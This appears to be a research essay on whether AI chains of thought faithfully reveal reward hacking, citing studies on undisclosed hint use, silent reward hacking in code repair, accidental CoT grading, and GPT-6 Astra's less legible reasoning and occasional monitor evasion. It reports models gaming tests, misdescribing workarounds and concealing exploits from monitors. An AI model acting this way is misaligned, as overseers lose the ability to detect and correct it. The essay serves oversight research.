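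*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises a study in which Chen and colleagues tested models with six kinds of hint. When models used a hint, they disclosed it in well under 20% of cases. They also failed to mention reward hacking, even though they had not been trained against a monitor. RL that scored only outcomes made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. Chen and colleagues concluded that reading the chain of thought can flag undesired behaviour but cannot rule it out. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a related result in which RL made models rely more on hints and other shortcuts without a proportional increase in disclosure.

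When a model uses a hint but doesn't mention it, the omission misleads a monitor that reads its reasoning, whether or not the model intended it. Using a hint is not necessarily reward hacking, and the omission may not be deceptive, since the model could have picked up the hint through an internal process that its written reasoning doesn't reflect, as a person might pick a familiar brand without knowing why.

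*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a version of this in code repair "silent reward hacking". The model writes a table of expected answers that passes the visible tests, while its chain of thought describes a genuine search for the bug. In the paper's training setup, the reward for code repair depends only on those tests. The model can earn the reward without fooling anyone who reads its reasoning, so this is a useful setting for studying concealment when there is no monitor.

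How much thinking an exploit requires seems to affect whether the model mentions it. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, finds that models often reveal their intent when a hack takes several steps of reasoning and a lot of exploration, but frequently leave simpler hacks unmentioned. This may explain why o3 wrote so openly about its exploits on METR's research engineering tasks. An agent probably needs to write things down to trace its way through a running scorer, but not to copy an answer from the prompt.

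Experiments that alter the reasoning have produced similar results. Lanham and colleagues added mistakes to models' chains of thought, or paraphrased them, and checked whether the answers changed. An answer that stays the same despite a serious mistake probably didn't depend on the written reasoning. Larger models seemed less faithful. The later *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* instead reports that how much a model relies on its written reasoning depends on how hard the problem is and how developers trained the model, not on the model's size. On either account, once a model can do a task without writing out its reasoning, a monitor has less to read, even if nobody has ever penalised the model for what it wrote.

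Rewarding a model for its reasoning can still make that reasoning less faithful. A reward model scores only the text and can't check whether the stated reasons produced the answer, so it may score a plausible explanation above a faithful one. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that models trained only on outcomes were better at admitting that they had used planted cues than models trained with reward models that evaluated the chain of thought. It calls this measure narrow, since a model might admit using a cue and still misrepresent the rest of its reasoning.

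### Accidental grading of the chain of thought

A clean test of the retrospective claim would compare models whose training put pressure on the chain of thought with models whose training did not, but it is hard to be sure which released models had no such pressure. In 2026 OpenAI built a system to look for accidental grading of the chain of thought in its past training, and found it in some RL runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, several Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two smaller models. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, which it defines as how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model is reward hacking.

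Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and it went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error had already affected a smaller number of Opus 4.6's training episodes.

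Redwood reviewed OpenAI's findings and judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. Graders' access to the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the scores they gave, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. In OpenAI's experiments, comparable or larger amounts of pressure also did not change several properties of the reasoning.

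The same evidence could miss a rare but important change. Redwood imagined a model that mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and a grader that marks it down only then. The affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so this would happen in about 15 attempts per million. (Redwood's post gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) Over a very large training run, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal with little change in an overall monitorability score. Redwood estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the accident had suppressed something of this kind.

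The amount of pressure on the models depends on the total amount of RL, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. A grader that reacts to the reasoning in one attempt out of ten thousand might have no effect in a small experiment but a noticeable one in a run many thousands of times larger. Outsiders therefore can't use the finding of "no clear reduction" to set a firm upper limit on the reduction.

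### GPT-6 Astra's shorter reasoning

In December 2025 OpenAI reported fairly reassuring results. It built 13 evaluations of monitorability and found that in almost every setting a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. In two large RL runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and did not materially decline afterwards. OpenAI cautioned that these were only two runs and that larger ones might turn out differently.

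Nine months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra (2026) reported that monitorability had fallen relative to GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI measures monitorability with a score that depends on how much misbehaviour a monitor catches and how much innocent behaviour it clears. In its simplest form, such a score multiplies the two rates. A monitor that catches 90% of misbehaviour and clears 80% of innocent runs would get 0.72, and one that flags everything would get 0.

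Most of the decline occurred because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought and more often left them empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared chains of similar, longer length, the gap between the models largely closed in several tests but not in two others. In those two, a change OpenAI had made to the task affected Astra's answers, but the rationale in its reasoning appeared to be independent of the change. Chen and colleagues' models had failed to mention hints in much the same way.

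On coding tasks that it could not complete honestly, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary reorganisation of code, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol said more explicitly that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI thought Astra's wording was not necessarily deliberate and was consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning. The monitor was also part of the problem, because it drew the line between innocent and suspicious behaviour in the wrong place for some of these cases.

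Astra was not told to hide anything in any of these tests. OpenAI stresses that its more worrying findings, on Astra's ability to evade monitors, come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade them. But in one evaluation, telling Astra only that a monitor would read its chain of thought could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately, and it occasionally escaped the monitor as a result. The system card also mentions some cases in which Astra tried to evade monitoring simply because it knew about the monitoring, and contrasts this with GPT-5.6 Sol.

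Training pressure may have contributed to Astra's concealment. According to OpenAI's system card, training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions when they came up. A penalty can only follow misconduct that a grader detects, so Astra was under pressure to avoid detection in its actions and outputs. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct grading of Astra's chain of thought, but the pressure on actions and outputs could have spilled over into its reasoning. OpenAI was still investigating the cause.

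The penalties may also have had a good effect. In one test, a model could attack a planted decoy to steal the answer to a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra in none. OpenAI could observe these attacks directly, so a less revealing chain of thought can't explain the difference, though awareness of the test might.

Another result that OpenAI cites is easier to question because OpenAI says it judged misalignment from the chain of thought. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. If Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information, the flags could fall further than the misbehaviour does. METR had advised in 2025 that if blatant reward hacking disappeared, evaluators should check more carefully that developers had really fixed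 the problem.

A change in architecture is another possible cause of less legible reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at Astra's use of looped Transformers. A looped Transformer passes information through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes each word. The experts mainly feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could not read the models' reasoning at all. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't explain the rise in Astra's control over its chain of thought.

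### Three reasons a model can look open

A model may hack openly, and explain in full what it is doing, because being noticed carries no penalty. This is a plausible account of o3's behaviour in METR's tests. It also explains why adding a monitor's verdict to the reward, as Baker and colleagues did, could change a model's behaviour so much.

o3's openness also counts against the idea that it was protecting its exploits from correction, the motive for hiding that Taylor and colleagues described in 2016. It does not count against their argument itself, which applies to agents that care whether people will change them. Anthropic's model that learned to hack in production RL is a better example for their side, since it pretended to share its developers' aims although its training had not rewarded pretence.

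Alternatively, the model may be unable to hide what it has done. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented this limitation as a safeguard. OpenAI tests it by pairing ordinary questions with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. Among chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. If a model can hardly keep its reasoning in lowercase when asked, its open discussion of its hacks is weak evidence that it has no reason to conceal them.

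That safeguard has weakened but not disappeared. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could do the reasoning a task requires while hiding it in unrelated text. In one example, Astra followed an instruction to think about something else and still answered a trivia question correctly, presumably because it could recall the answer without reasoning. On harder tasks, it would still have to write out its reasoning. But as models improve, they can do more without written reasoning. AISI's results suggest that, without a chain of thought, Astra may be able to complete tasks about ten times as long as earlier models could. OpenAI found that better control over reasoning was correlated with this ability, and that this control increased during RL.

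Finally, a model may be hiding hacks that nobody has noticed. Suppose a model commits 100 hacks and discusses 60 of them in its chain of thought. A monitor catches 95% of the hacks the model discusses and 10% of the others. Investigators then know of 57 hacks that the model discussed and 4 that it did not, so the model appears to discuss 93% of its hacks when it actually discusses 60%. The studies that found the most concealment avoided this bias by using a planted hint or a visible change in the task to establish independently what the model had done. Developers usually have no such check in ordinary work.

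Models can therefore hide what they have done without having been trained against a monitor. They leave influences and hacks out of their chains of thought, and they are less candid in their answers than in their reasoning. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that penalising a model for hacks that a monitor notices makes concealment more likely. Most known cases of deliberate evasion also come from models that were trained this way or explicitly told to evade, though Astra is a partial exception because it reacted to merely knowing about a monitor.

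The claim that pressure causes concealment is almost impossible to test in its broadest form. If "pressure" includes every reward for a report that sounds successful, all commercial models have been under it, and any concealment they show will seem to confirm the claim. Researchers could make progress by training copies of one model on tasks with planted exploits, where they can check directly whether a copy used one. One copy would face no penalty, another would lose reward for exploits noticed in its output, and a third would lose reward for exploits noticed in its chain of thought. If the copy with no penalty omitted its exploits from its reports as often as the others did, the cause would have to be something other than pressure against detection.
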